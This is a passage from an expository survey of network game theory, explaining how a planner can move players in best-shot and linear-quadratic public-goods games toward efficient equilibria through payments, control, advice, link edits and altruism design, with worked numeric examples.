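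Dall'Asta and colleagues note that players who heavily discount the future would behave as if they were short-sighted. In one of their examples, a firm wants employees to share cars so that it needs fewer parking spaces. Investing means taking the car, and an employee rides as a passenger if a friend is driving. Short-sightedness is more plausible for these employees than for a town deciding whether to keep a fire brigade.

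### Trying moves and reversing the bad ones

Dall'Asta and colleagues designed their procedure for a planner who doesn't know the best equilibrium and sees only who is investing. Starting from any equilibrium, each trial works as follows:

1. The planner picks a non-investor at random, pays that player to invest, and waits for the others to settle into a new equilibrium.
2. If the new equilibrium has no more investors than the old one, she keeps it.
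3. If it has *d* more investors, she keeps it with probability *t*^(−ε*d*), where *t* is the number of the trial and ε is a positive constant.
4. Otherwise, she uses payments to return the players who changed to their old actions.

This is simulated annealing, a standard optimisation method. Accepting some worse equilibria early helps the planner escape equilibria that no single trial can improve. She accepts worse ones less often as *t* grows.

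Let *N* be the number of equilibria and Δ the difference between the largest and smallest numbers of investors in them. Dall'Asta and colleagues prove that if ε is below 1/(*N*Δ), the probability that the procedure reaches an equilibrium with the fewest investors tends to one as time goes to infinity. The proof uses their result, mentioned earlier, that such steps can connect any two equilibria.

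The guarantee has little practical value even for small networks. On the 20-player network with 128 equilibria, ε must be below 1/(128 × 4), or 1/512. The planner would then accept an extra investor with probability above one half until at least trial 2⁵¹², a number with 155 digits.

In simulations, Dall'Asta and colleagues therefore used values of ε that were 10 to 1,000 times the limit. They tested 50 random networks in which every player had four links and 50 networks with hubs. Each network had 20 players. On the four-link networks, at least half the runs found the best equilibrium, even with the largest ε. The procedure did worse on the hub networks, although only 6% of their equilibria were traps, compared with almost 28% on the four-link networks. Traps on the hub networks could have many more investors than the best equilibrium.

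Choosing the best-connected players as investors can lead to such a trap. On one of the networks with hubs, the best equilibrium has four investors, two of whom have only three links, while a player with ten links does not invest.

Darvariu and colleagues ran the procedure on a computer, where rejecting an equilibrium affects no one. With real players, every trial changes what people do, even if the planner later reverses it. Suppose only the hub of the star invests, which is already the best equilibrium. The planner next tries paying a leaf to invest, after which the hub stops and the other leaves start. Welfare falls from 5.5 to 3.5, and she has to pay the hub to reverse the change. She then repeats the process because she can't tell that she had already found the best equilibrium. A planner who knows the network would do better to find the target equilibrium on a computer and then move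 players there directly.

### Payments between neighbours

In *Efficient equilibria in a public goods game*, Komarovsky, Levit and colleagues show that every pure equilibrium of the best-shot game is Pareto efficient, meaning no change can make one player better off without making another worse off. Any move to a better equilibrium therefore leaves some player worse off, such as the hub of the star. But the players who gain could compensate that player, so the planner need not pay.

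In *Incentive-based search for efficient equilibria of the public goods game*, Levit, Komarovsky and colleagues (2018) built a procedure in which players who are unhappy with their outcome offer their neighbours payments to switch.

If each leaf of the star pays the hub 0.11 a round for investing, the hub gets 1.05 and each leaf gets 0.89, so everyone is better off than when only the leaves invested. The leaves can stop paying once they have all stopped investing. But each leaf would rather let the others pay, so the payment creates another free-rider problem. A leaf acting alone would have to offer the hub slightly more than the 0.5 a round she would gain.

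Lasting payments can also sustain an outcome that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. On the two joined stars, welfare is highest when both hubs invest, but each hub would gain 0.5 by stopping. Suppose each of a hub's five leaves pays her 0.101 for every round in which she invests. She receives 0.505, which is more than she would gain by stopping. If one leaf stopped paying, the total would fall to 0.404 and the hub would stop investing. The leaf would have to invest herself at a cost of 0.5, so she does better to keep paying 0.101.

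Levit and colleagues show that their procedure can stabilise an outcome that maximises welfare in the standard best-shot game. In a more general version, where players benefit further when several neighbours invest, the procedure turns any starting outcome into a stable one with at least as much welfare. In their experiments, best-response dynamics alone tended to reduce welfare from its starting level.

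The procedure can stabilise the welfare maximum but does not always find it. When Darvariu and colleagues ran it from random starting points, it reached lower welfare than their tree search. They also note that its end states need not be maximal independent sets. This can happen in the joined stars, where transfers can keep two neighbouring hubs investing.

### Controlling a few players

Some planners can dictate a few people's actions for a time, as a health authority does when it orders someone to isolate. Eksin and Paarporn (2020), in *Control of Learning in Anticoordination Network Games*, look for the smallest amount of control that works in an anti-coordination game. Their players belong to two types, such as healthy and sick, and only links between different types matter. Each player chooses a level of activity *a*ᵢ between 0 (isolation) and 1 (normal life), and her payoff is

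*u*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ(1 − *c* Σ *a*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over her neighbours of the other type. The constant *c* measures how strongly she wants to avoid risky contact, and it can differ between the types. Her best response is 1 if *c* times her neighbours' total activity is below 1, and 0 if it is above 1. If *c* is above 1 for both types, each player wants to be active only when none of her neighbours is, which is the same rule as in the best-shot game.

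The planner wants to eliminate risky links, which have an active player at both ends. This may conflict with maximizing welfare, measured by total payoffs. If *c* is very small, welfare is highest when everyone lives normally, but every link is then risky.

All players revise at once. With ordinary best responses, play can end up alternating forever between two states, a possibility that *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems* (2023) studies. Eksin and Paarporn use a more cautious rule. Players start undecided, and each commits to 0 or 1 only if that action would be best even if all her undecided neighbours chose it too. Committed players do not change their minds unless the planner intervenes, so play among *n* players settles within *n* steps, although some players may remain undecided.

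On a star where everyone remains undecided, controlling the hub for two steps is enough. The planner holds the hub at 0, and the leaves commit to 1. The hub's best response is then 0, so the planner can release her. If *c* is so low that everyone would choose 1 regardless, no equilibrium is free of risky links, and the planner has to hold the hub at 0 permanently.

A line of 101 players who alternate between the two types shows how much the required control can vary:

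| Value of *c* | Least control that works |
|---|---|
| Below ½ for both types | 50 players, permanently |
| Above 1 for the type at the ends of the line, between ½ and 1 for the other | Any one player, for two steps |
| Above 1 for both types | 25 players, for two steps |

In the middle case, a player with the lower *c* is active unless both her neighbours are. If the planner makes one such player active, her neighbours, who have the higher *c*, commit to 0. The next players along then have at most one active neighbour, so they commit to 1, and the decisions spread to both ends of the line. When *c* is above 1 for both types, the spread stops at those next players, because each still has an undecided neighbour who might become active. The planner then has to intervene in many places, as in the best-shot game.

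Eksin and Paarporn propose two methods for general networks. One, the vertex-cover policy, first lets the players decide as much as they can. The planner then finds the smallest set of players that includes at least one end of every link that is still risky or undecided, and holds those players at 0. A linear programme can find this set quickly because links run only between the two types. The planner may also have to control some players who had chosen 0, since they may want to become active when their neighbours stop. The policy does not use the chain of decisions that controlling one player can start.

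The greedy policy uses these chains. For each player who is active or undecided, the planner simulates fixing that player's action at 0 and at 1, and counts how many risky or undecided links disappear once the others have responded. The planner then controls the player whose fixed action removes the most links, and repeats this until none remain. In experiments on random networks, this policy required much less control than choosing players at random. It probably matched the best fixed set of controlled players in most cases, and in the worst case it used at most twice the optimal amount of control.

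### Advice that some players follow

Advice takes fewer resources than payment or control if enough people follow it. In *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, Balcan, Blum and Mansour model a campaign in which the planner recommends an action to every player. Each player independently follows the recommendation with probability α, and the rest play best responses until they settle. The campaign's effect then wears off, and everyone plays best responses until they reach an equilibrium.

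Suppose only the leaves of the star invest, and the planner advises the hub to invest and the leaves to stop. If the hub follows the advice, all the leaves stop and the move succeeds. If she doesn't, it succeeds only if all five leaves stop, because she won't invest while even one leaf does. The chance of success is therefore α + (1 − α)α⁵, which is about 52% for α = 0.5 and just over 10% for α = 0.1.

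Advice is much more effective in covering games. Balcan, Krehbiel and colleagues (2018) studied these games in *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games by Exposing Global Information*, with homeless shelters and sensor networks in mind. In the simplest version, a link is covered if at least one of its two players invests. An investor pays her cost, and a non-investor pays a penalty for each of her uncovered links. With a cost of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, the star has the same two equilibria as before. But if one leaf follows the advice to stop, the hub has an uncovered link and prefers to invest. The campaign fails only if all six players ignore it, so the chance of success is 98% for α = 0.5 and 47% for α = 0.1.

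For these games, the paper proves that the expected cost of the final equilibrium is at most a constant times the cost of the advertised outcome. The constant depends on α and on the range of costs and penalties, but not on the number of players.

If the campaign tells a player to invest and her cost is below the penalty for one uncovered link, a single neighbour who follows advice not to invest is enough to make her invest. A well-connected player is therefore unlikely to stay out. Suppose the campaign tells *d* of her neighbours not to invest. At the end of the campaign, she stays out only if none of them follows the advice, which has probability at most (1 − α)^*d*. At most *d* neighbours then invest in her place, so the expected number of replacements is at most *d*(1 − α)^*d*. For α = 0.1, this bound is 3.5 with 10 such neighbours and 0.26 with 50.

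The guarantee is weaker when more than two players can cover the same area, for example when several counties could host a shelter for it. The final cost may then grow with the square of the advertised cost. A better campaign advertises investors who each cover many areas that no other advertised investor covers. With probability at least 1 − 1/*n*, it brings the cost within a factor of order Δ₂ log *n* of the minimum, where Δ₂ is the largest number of areas that any two players could both cover.

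In other games with substitutes, advice works only if most players follow it. In a cut game, for example, each player's cost is the number of neighbours who choose the same action as she does. Balcan, Blum and Mansour found that when players have many links, there is a threshold at α = ½, where α is the fraction of players who follow the advice. Below the threshold, the outcome can be about as bad as the worst equilibrium, while above it the cost is within a constant factor of the minimum. The followers have to outnumber the rest because each player responds to what most of her neighbours do.

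All these results assume that some players will follow advice against their own interest. On the star, a hub who follows the advice while a leaf still invests loses 0.5 a round, and is also worse off in the final equilibrium. Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2013), in *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy*, concede that selfish players "might not care" about the recommendation. They propose a model in which every player switches randomly between following the advice and playing a best response, and later commits to one or the other. The 2018 paper proves a similar constant-factor guarantee for simple covering games under this model. But players must still try the advice with some minimum probability, and the model does not explain why a player who expects to lose by it would do so.

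Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, discuss traffic games with so many drivers that no single one affects congestion. Route recommendations cannot influence fully rational drivers in these games, since the equilibria are the same with or without recommendations. In the paper's simulations, recommendations did steer drivers who used Q-learning towards the best outcome, but the system chose its recommendations by predicting how these drivers would react. Carissimo and colleagues suspect that recommendations would not work on no-regret learners, whom a planner can steer with payments.

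Rational players have more reason to follow advice in a best-shot game, because it has several equilibria. If everyone expects the others to follow a recommended equilibrium, following it is a best response. On the star, the leaves would also gain from a move to the equilibrium in which only the hub invests. If all five stopped investing together, each would lose 0.5 a round until the hub's next turn. The hub would then start investing without payment, and each leaf would be 0.5 a round better off than before the move. But if even one leaf doubted the others and kept investing, the hub would stay out. Advice alone therefore works only if the planner persuades either the hub, who would lose from the move, or all five leaves, who would gain. A subsidy to the hub works even if no player trusts the others to follow the plan.

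## Adding and removing links to create an equilibrium

Temporary payments, control and advice can move players from one equilibrium to another, but they cannot sustain an outcome that is not an equilibrium. Adding or removing links can make such an outcome last by turning it into an equilibrium. On the two joined stars, for example, the planner can pay once to remove the link between the hubs instead of paying both hubs indefinitely to invest.

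*Inducing Equilibria in Networked Public Goods Games through Network Structure Modification* (Kempe, Yu and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies how a planner can find edits of this kind within a fixed budget. In the model, each player either invests or does not, and links run both ways. Each pair of players has a price for removing their link if they have one, or adding it if they do not. An infinite price rules out an edit, and if every price is 1, the budget is a limit on the number of edits.

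A planner might add links by introducing people to one another, or weaken links by making contact harder, as the police do when they monitor certain relationships in a criminal organisation. The model assumes that players accept the links they are given. If players choose their own links, the planner can only subsidise those links.

### From payoffs to numbers of neighbours

Suppose *n* of a player's neighbours invest. She gets *g*(*n* + 1) − *c* if she invests too and *g*(*n*) if she doesn't, where *c* is her cost and the benefit *g* never falls as more people invest. Investing is therefore a best response when

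*g*(*n* + 1) − *g*(*n*) ≥ *c*.

Kempe and colleagues assume that an indifferent player invests. Everything the planner needs to know about a player's payoffs is then contained in the set *D* of values of *n* that satisfy this inequality. The shape of *D* depends on how benefits grow:

- If each further investor adds less than the one before (concave benefits), *D* runs from 0 up to some maximum. In the best-shot game, *D* is {0}.
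- If each further investor adds more (convex benefits), *D* runs from some minimum upwards, as in a coordination game.
- If benefits grow faster at first and then level off (sigmoid benefits), *D* is an unbroken range. Suppose a job needs two people, costs each of them 1 and is worth 2 to anyone who does it or has a neighbour who does. A player then wants to help when exactly one neighbour does, so *D* is {1}.
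- If benefits can grow in any pattern, *D* can be any set, including one with gaps such as {0, 3}.

Adding or removing links changes how many investing neighbours a player has but not her set *D*. The planner therefore has to arrange the links so that each player's number of investing neighbours is in her own *D* if she is meant to invest and outside it if she is not.

### Four goals

Kempe and colleagues considered four goals a planner might have. In the table, "easy" means an algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time for any prices, and "hard" means the problem is NP-hard.

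| Benefits | Everyone invests | Exactly a given group invests | At least a given group invests | At least *r* players invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pattern | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Sigmoid | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Convex | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Concave | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |

The easy goals specify what every player should do, so the planner knows which links matter. With the other two, she must also work out who else will invest.

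All four goals concern investment, not welfare. In a best-shot game with equal costs, an equilibrium with more investors has lower welfare, so a planner who wants high welfare should not aim for at least *r* investors. She should instead choose a target group and make exactly that group invest. The edits are easy to find because *D* is {0} for everyone. She removes every link between two members of the group and adds the cheapest available link to the group for each outsider who has none.

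The choice of group still affects both welfare and the number of edits needed. On the joined stars with a cost of 0.5, removing the link between the hubs takes one edit and allows a welfare of 11. If the planner instead uses five edits to link the first hub to the second hub's five leaves, the first hub can serve all twelve players alone, and welfare is 11.5. Choosing the best group and the edits together is NP-hard, because with a budget of zero it is the problem of finding the best equilibrium of the existing game.

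### Turning link edits into a pairing problem

The algorithm for the easy cases translates link edits into a perfect matching, a set of links that pairs each node of a network with exactly one other node. Edmonds showed in 1965 how to find perfect matchings in polynomial time. When links have weights, a perfect matching with the smallest total weight can also be found in polynomial time.

Four players are linked in a square (1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1) and face the job that needs two people. If everyone helps, each player has two helping neighbours and would rather stop. The only pure equilibrium is for nobody to help. The planner wants everyone to help, so each player must lose exactly one link. Removing 1–2 or 3–4 costs 1, and removing 2–3 or 4–1 costs 3.

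When the planner can only remove links and each player needs an exact number of them, a construction that Tutte published in 1954 is enough:

1. For each player, create one "slot" for every link she has to lose. In the square, each player gets one slot.
2. For each link, create two "ends", one for each of its players, and link the two ends to each other.
3. Link each end to all the slots of the player it belongs to.
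4. Find the cheapest perfect matching, where pairing an end with a slot costs half the price of removing that link.

A link stays if its two ends are paired with each other. If one end is paired with a slot instead, the other must be too, and the link is removed. In the square, suppose player 1's slot is paired with an end of 1–2. Player 2's slot must then be paired with the other end, so players 3 and 4 must lose 3–4. Removing 1–2 and 3–4 has a total cost of 2, while the only alternative, removing 2–3 and 4–1, has a total cost of 6. With 1–2 and 3–4 removed, the players form two separate pairs, and everyone helping is an equilibrium with a welfare of 4 instead of 0.

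Kempe and colleagues extended the construction to allow added links and ranges of acceptable numbers. Each missing link also gets two ends, and each player gets slots for additions as well as removals. Free "filler" nodes can be paired with slots the planner does not use.

For example, suppose one of five players has one link and needs between two and four. She gets three addition slots, one removal slot and one filler for each type of slot. An addition slot can also be paired with the removal slot, and then neither has any effect. At most two of her addition slots can therefore go unused, one paired with the filler and one with the removal slot, so she gains at least one link. If she loses her existing link, the removal slot is no longer available for pairing, so she must gain at least two. Either way, she ends up with at least two links.

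For 100 players, the network to be matched has at most about 30,000 nodes, however many combinations of edits there are.

If only a given group should invest, the planner starts with the players outside it. When an outsider's number of investing neighbours is in her range *D*, the planner either adds enough links between her and the group to raise the number above the range or removes enough to lower it below, whichever is cheaper. These edits don't affect the group's decisions, because outsiders do not invest. The planner then applies the matching method to the links within the group.

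### Why the other goals are hard

With convex benefits, more links can only encourage investment. Even so, Kempe and colleagues show that a planner who wants at least a given group to invest cannot simply add links where they are needed. Their proof uses the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a network contains *k* people who are all linked to one another.

Suppose the planner wants to know whether a network of ten people contains a clique of three. She adds a core of 30 players, all linked to one another, and wants at least the core to invest. Each player invests only if at least 32 neighbours do. A core player has 29 neighbours in the core, so needs three more who invest. New links cost 1 each and the budget is 90, just enough to give each core player three links to the original ten people.

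The people at the other end of those links must invest too. If the planner links every core player to the same three people, each of the three has 30 investing neighbours in the core and needs two more. The budget allows no further links, so the three must already be linked to one another. Spreading the links over more than three people doesn't help, because they would then have too few investing neighbours on average. The planner can therefore succeed only if the original network contains a clique of three, and finding the edits requires finding that clique.

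The goal of at least *r* investors is hard even when the planner can't edit the network. In the best-shot game, it means deciding whether the network has *r* players with no links between them, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

When benefits can follow any pattern, even getting everyone to invest is hard, because *D* can have gaps. A player with *D* = {0, 3} and three links must keep all of them or lose all of them, and each choice affects three other players. Kempe and colleagues trace this result to Cornuéjols, who proved in 1988 that the underlying problem is NP-hard in general when *D* can skip two or more consecutive numbers. Getting everyone to invest remains hard when removals are free and the planner cannot add links.

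### Five players on a line

Suppose five players stand in a line, and each chooses whether to invest at a cost of 1. Counting investors among herself and her neighbours, a player gets nothing for the first two and 3 for each one after that, so she invests only if at least two neighbours do.

The two players at the ends have only one neighbour each, so they never invest. The players next to them then have at most one investing neighbour, so they don't invest either, and neither does the player in the middle. In the only equilibrium, no one invests and welfare is 0.

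If the planner adds a link between the two ends, the line becomes a ring and everyone has two neighbours. Everyone investing is now an equilibrium in which each player gets 2, for a total of 10. No other single link makes this possible, because each end needs another neighbour and only this link gives one to both. If this link cost 5 and every other link cost 2, the planner would spend less by linking each end to the middle player, for a total of 4.

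*Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives a quick way to check such an edit when all players have the same cost and the same convex benefits. If investing requires *k* investing neighbours, the method repeatedly deletes any player with fewer than *k* neighbours left. The remaining players, called the *k*-core, can all invest in equilibrium. With *k* = 2, the method deletes everyone on the line and nobody on the ring.

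The new link makes the planner's target an equilibrium, but it does not get anyone to invest. If nobody on the ring invests, no player has an investing neighbour, so nobody gains by starting. "No one invests" is therefore still an equilibrium, and best-response dynamics that start there stay there. The edit still succeeds in the model of Kempe and colleagues, which requires only that at least one equilibrium of the new game meet the goal.

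No two unpaid players can be neighbours, as on the earlier ring where players switched only if both neighbours had, so the planner has to pay three of the five players to start the move. Paying each of them slightly more than 1 is enough, and she can stop once the other two have switched.

Payments alone could also get everyone on the original line to invest, but the planner would have to pay each end player at least 1 in every round. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's terms, adding the link lowers the price of the target from 2 to 0. Whether the link is worth buying depends on how long the planner wants the outcome to last.

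The joined stars show the same limitation when the planner removes a link. Suppose one hub and the other hub's five leaves invest, for a welfare of 9. After the planner removes the link between the hubs, the idle hub's five leaves still invest, so she has no reason to start investing. Welfare stays at 9 until the planner pays her to invest in their place.

Adding or removing a link moves players only if it changes someone's best response to what the others are already doing. In the best-shot game, this happens when a new link joins two investors or when removing a link cuts a player off from her only investing neighbour. A planner can also use these changes to move players out of a bad equilibrium, for example by briefly removing links on the star.

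### When a new link lowers welfare

Bramoullé and Kranton found that a new link can lower welfare by weakening the incentive to provide the good. In a best-shot game, whether welfare falls can depend on which player responds first.

Suppose the hub of a six-player star invests, as does a seventh player with no links. If investing costs 0.5, welfare is 6. The planner then links the seventh player to the hub, hoping that one investor will serve everyone. If the seventh player revises first, she stops investing and welfare rises to 6.5. If the hub revises first, she stops investing, the five leaves have to invest for themselves, and welfare falls to 4.

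Removing the link afterwards does not make the hub invest again, because it now has five investing leaves and no reason to do so. The planner can avoid the problem by paying the hub slightly more than 0.5 a round to keep investing until the seventh player has stopped.

This cannot happen with convex benefits, where an extra link never gives an investor a reason to stop investing. A planner who wants more investment in such a game never needs to remove a link, even if removal is free.

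### When no pure equilibrium exists

The best-shot game with two-way links always has a pure equilibrium, whatever links the planner adds or removes. Klimm and Stahlberg (2023), in *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs*, proved this for all games in which each player invests only while the number of investing neighbours is at or below some limit, which can differ between players. From any starting point, best responses lead to an equilibrium in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the size of the game. Adding or removing links doesn't change the limits, so the result still applies to the edited network.

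The guarantee does not cover all the games that Kempe and colleagues consider. If one of two neighbours has concave benefits and the other has convex ones, they may have no pure equilibrium, like the matching-pennies players described earlier. *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* shows that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete in general, but easy if the network is a tree or if everyone is linked to everyone else.

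The problem can be hard even if all players follow the same rule. In *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs*, Gilboa and Nisan (2022) proved that for some simple rules it is NP-complete to decide whether there is an equilibrium other than the trivial one in which nobody invests. *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games* (2023) extends this to every rule in which *D* is finite and the player's willingness to invest does not simply fall as more neighbours invest. One such rule is to invest when exactly zero or two neighbours do.

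A planner with a specific target can avoid this problem, because she only has to check that each player is playing a best response in the target. But she faces it if she wants to know whether the edited game has other equilibria that players might reach instead.

One-way links can also rule out a pure equilibrium, as in the best-shot ring of three players described earlier, where each benefits only from the next one's investment. Suppose the planner removes the link through which player 3 benefits from player 1. Player 3 now has to invest for herself, so player 2, who benefits from player 3, does not invest, and player 1, who benefits from player 2, does. This is the only equilibrium, and players taking turns reach it from any starting point. Unlike the link added to the line of five, this edit both creates an equilibrium and moves the players to it.

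For larger networks with one-way links, *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games* (2024) cites a proof by Papadimitriou and Peng that deciding whether a best-shot game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete. The 2024 paper also proves that when players can randomise, finding even an approximate equilibrium is computationally hard. In an approximate equilibrium, players may use actions that fall short of their best payoff by up to a fixed amount, and the result holds for any amount below ½. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (2025) studies when pure equilibria exist if there are also limits on how players can share the good.

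Networks that resemble trees are easier to analyse. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (2026) re-examines a bound on the time needed to find a pure equilibrium. With two actions per player, the bound grows as 2^((Δ+1)*w*), where Δ is the largest number of links any player has and *w* is the treewidth, a measure of how far the network is from being a tree. This factor is about 33,000 for Δ = 4 and *w* = 3, and about 10³³ for Δ = 10 and *w* = 10. Adding links can raise both Δ and *w*, so a link that makes a target equilibrium possible may also make the rest of the game harder to analyse. On the line of five players, linking the two ends raises the treewidth from 1 to 2 and the factor from 8 to 64.

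These papers from 2024 to 2026 all take the network as given. They help a planner understand the game that an edit would produce, but not decide which edits to make.

### Changing who cares about whom

Some networks are hard to change. During a pandemic, for example, a government has limited control over who meets whom, but it can appeal to people's concern for those they might infect. In *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games*, Yu, Kempe and Vorobeychik (2021) keep the original network fixed and let the planner change how much players care about one another.

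Player *i* gives a weight *a*ᵢⱼ to the benefit that neighbour *j* receives. In the target, let Δⱼ be the benefit that *j* would lose if *i* stopped investing, and let θᵢ be *i*'s cost minus her own benefit from investing. Player *i* is willing to invest if

Σ *a*ᵢⱼΔⱼ ≥ θᵢ.

Similarly, for a player who should not invest, the benefits her neighbours would gain from her investing, multiplied by her weights, must add up to no more than θᵢ.

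On the joined stars, suppose the target is for both hubs to invest, at a cost of 0.5 each. Each hub gets the good from the other, so θᵢ is 0.5. If a hub stopped investing, each of her leaves would lose 1, while the other hub would lose nothing. A hub therefore keeps investing if her weights on her five leaves add up to at least 0.5, for example 0.1 for each leaf. The leaves have no reason to invest, because everyone around them already has the good. The outcome with a welfare of 11 is now an equilibrium, although the link between the hubs remains and nobody receives money.

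Each of the planner's campaigns raises or lowers certain weights at a given cost per unit. If she can run each campaign at any strength, the weights and the equilibrium conditions depend linearly on her spending, so linear programming finds the cheapest combination in polynomial time. Suppose a hub's weights on its five leaves must rise by a total of 0.5. A neighbourhood meeting raises all five weights at a cost of 4 per unit, and a personal introduction raises one of them at a cost of 1 per unit. The meeting is cheaper, at 0.4 rather than 0.5, because it has to raise each weight by only 0.1.

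Often the planner can only run a campaign in full or not at all. Suppose a player's weighted total has to rise by 10. One new tie of concern would add 9 at a cost of 8, and two others would each add 5 at a cost of 5. If the planner could buy part of a tie, she would buy the first and a fifth of another, for a total cost of 9. If she has to buy whole ties, her cheapest option is the two smaller ones, for a total cost of 10, even though the first adds more per unit of cost.

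This is the knapsack problem, so the all-or-nothing version is NP-complete even if each campaign creates only one tie, nobody cares about anyone at the start and the planner wants everyone to invest. But when concern can run one way, each tie affects only the player who feels it, which limits the difficulty because the planner can treat players separately. Yu and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a solution within any chosen percentage of the lowest cost. The exact answer can also be found in polynomial time if either the costs or the benefits are whole numbers that do not grow too fast with the number of players.

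Ties that must be mutual are harder to plan, since a tie that leads one player to invest may also lead the other to invest when the target requires that player not to. When only some players should invest, deciding whether any set of mutual ties works is NP-complete, even with an unlimited budget. When everyone should invest, the planner can solve the one-way problem and make every new tie mutual, which costs at most slightly more than twice the minimum. If each additional investor also adds the same fixed amount to every neighbour's benefit, only the number of ties matters, and the matching method for link edits gives an exact answer.

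*Altruism, Collectivism and Egalitarianism* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compares other forms of concern. Egalitarian players care about whichever of their chosen neighbours is worst off. With such players and a fixed target, the planner's problem is easy if concern can run one way. If concern must be mutual, the problem is NP-hard in general but easy on trees. With altruism, the problem is hard even on trees.

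In the collectivist version, players value each neighbour's benefit as much as their own. A player's gain from switching then equals the change in social welfare, so the outcome with the highest welfare is always an equilibrium. But players can still get stuck in a worse equilibrium. If only the five leaves of the star invest, welfare is 3.5. It would fall to 3 if the hub started investing or a leaf stopped, so no player switches.

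Changing who cares about whom, like adding a link, can thus make a target equilibrium possible without moving players to it. Yu and colleagues assume that the planner can suggest an equilibrium and that players will follow it unless they would gain by deviating. They also assume that a player can care about more people without caring less about each one. If her total concern is limited, a new tie may weaken the existing ties that keep her investing.

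## Dividing a budget between players and links when effort is continuous

In most of the games so far, a player either acts or does not. Many decisions are instead about how much to do, such as how long a student studies or how much a firm spends on research. Economists often model these with the linear-quadratic game. Player *i* chooses a level of effort *a*ᵢ and gets

*a*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ + β Σ *g*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ) − ½*a*ᵢ²,

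where the sum runs over the other players. Her standalone incentive *b*ᵢ is what a unit of effort earns her when nobody else makes an effort, *g*ᵢⱼ is the strength of her link to player *j*, and ½*a*ᵢ² is the cost of her effort. Efforts are complements if β is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

Her best response is the effort at which one more unit would earn as much as it costs, which is *a*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ + β Σ *g*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ. In equilibrium this equation holds for every player at once. If *a* and *b* are the lists of efforts and incentives and *G* is the matrix of link strengths, the equations become *a* = *b* + β*Ga*, and the solution is

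*a* = (*I* − β*G*)^(−1) *b*,

where *I* is the identity matrix.

On the six-player star, suppose β = 0.2, every link has strength 1 and every standalone incentive is 1. The hub's effort is then 1 plus 0.2 times the leaves' total effort, and each leaf's effort is 1 plus 0.2 times the hub's. In equilibrium, the hub's effort is 2.5 and each leaf's is 1.5.

### One equilibrium to shift

The formula adds up effects that travel along links. A player responds to her own incentive, then to her neighbours' responses, then to the responses of their neighbours, and so on. Each step multiplies the effect by β*G*, so the total is finite only if the effects shrink.

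The eigenvalues of *G* determine how small β must be for the effects to shrink. An eigenvector of *G* assigns each player a number such that the sum of her neighbours' numbers, weighted by link strength, is a fixed multiple of her own. That multiple is the eigenvalue. On the star, one eigenvector gives the hub √5 and each leaf 1, with an eigenvalue of √5, or about 2.24. The effects shrink if β times the largest eigenvalue, ignoring signs, is below 1, so on the star β must lie between about −0.45 and 0.45. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2020) assumes this condition because it guarantees that the game has exactly one equilibrium, which is stable.

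If efforts are stronger substitutes than this, several equilibria can exist. Suppose two linked players each have a standalone incentive of 1, β is −2 and effort cannot be negative. In one equilibrium the first player exerts 1 and the second exerts 0, and in another they swap roles. A planner who prefers one of these equilibria faces the same kind of problem as on the best-shot star.

When the condition holds, there is only one equilibrium, so the planner shifts it by changing players' incentives or links instead of choosing among several. A temporary payment therefore has no lasting effect, because efforts return to their old values once the incentives do.

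### Which players to target

Galeotti and colleagues consider a planner who can change players' standalone incentives before they choose their efforts. Each change costs its square, so doubling a change quadruples its cost, and the total cannot exceed a budget *C*. In an earlier version of the paper, Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017) show how such a cost can arise when each node is a large population whose members choose whether to act. The planner first pays those who are almost willing to act anyway, and each further person needs a larger payment, so total spending grows with the square of the change.

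In equilibrium each player's payoff is ½*a*ᵢ², so welfare is half the sum of squared efforts. Suppose two linked players each have a standalone incentive of 3, and the planner has a budget of 2. Each change in the table uses the whole budget.

| Change in the two incentives | Welfare if β = ½ | Welfare if β = −½ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 4 |
| Both up by 1 | 64 | 7.1 |
| One up by 1, the other down by 1 | 36.4 | 8 |
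| One up by 1.30, the other down by 0.55 | 45.9 | 8.5 |

Raising both incentives is best when efforts are complements, because each player's extra effort encourages the other. When they are substitutes, each player's extra effort discourages the other, so raising both wastes much of the budget. The planner then does better to encourage one player and discourage the other, and the last row shows the best she can do.

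The calculation behind this splits each change in incentives into principal components, which are the eigenvectors of the network. For the pair, one component moves both incentives by the same amount in the same direction (eigenvalue 1), and the other moves them by the same amount in opposite directions (eigenvalue −1). A change in incentives along a component with eigenvalue λ changes efforts in the same pattern, multiplied by 1/(1 − βλ). If β = ½, the multiplier is 2 when incentives move in the same direction and ⅔ when they move in opposite directions. If β = −½, the multipliers swap.

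Components do not interfere with one another, so the planner can compare the return on each. Let α be the square of a component's multiplier, and let μ be the welfare gained from one more unit of budget. Where the status quo already contains some of a component, the best proportional change to it is

½α/(μ − ½α).

The proportional change is largest for the component with the largest α, which has the highest eigenvalue under complements and the lowest under substitutes. In the example with substitutes, μ is 2 and α is 4/9 for moving together, so the planner raises the common part of the incentives by an eighth, from 3 to 3.375. She spends the rest of the budget on moving the players apart.

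On the star, the top component changes the hub's incentive about 2.2 times as much as each leaf's, in the same direction. The bottom component changes incentives in the same proportions, but moves the hub's in the opposite direction to the leaves'. In larger networks, the top component also changes central players' incentives more than other players', while the bottom component divides players into two groups, with most links running between the groups.

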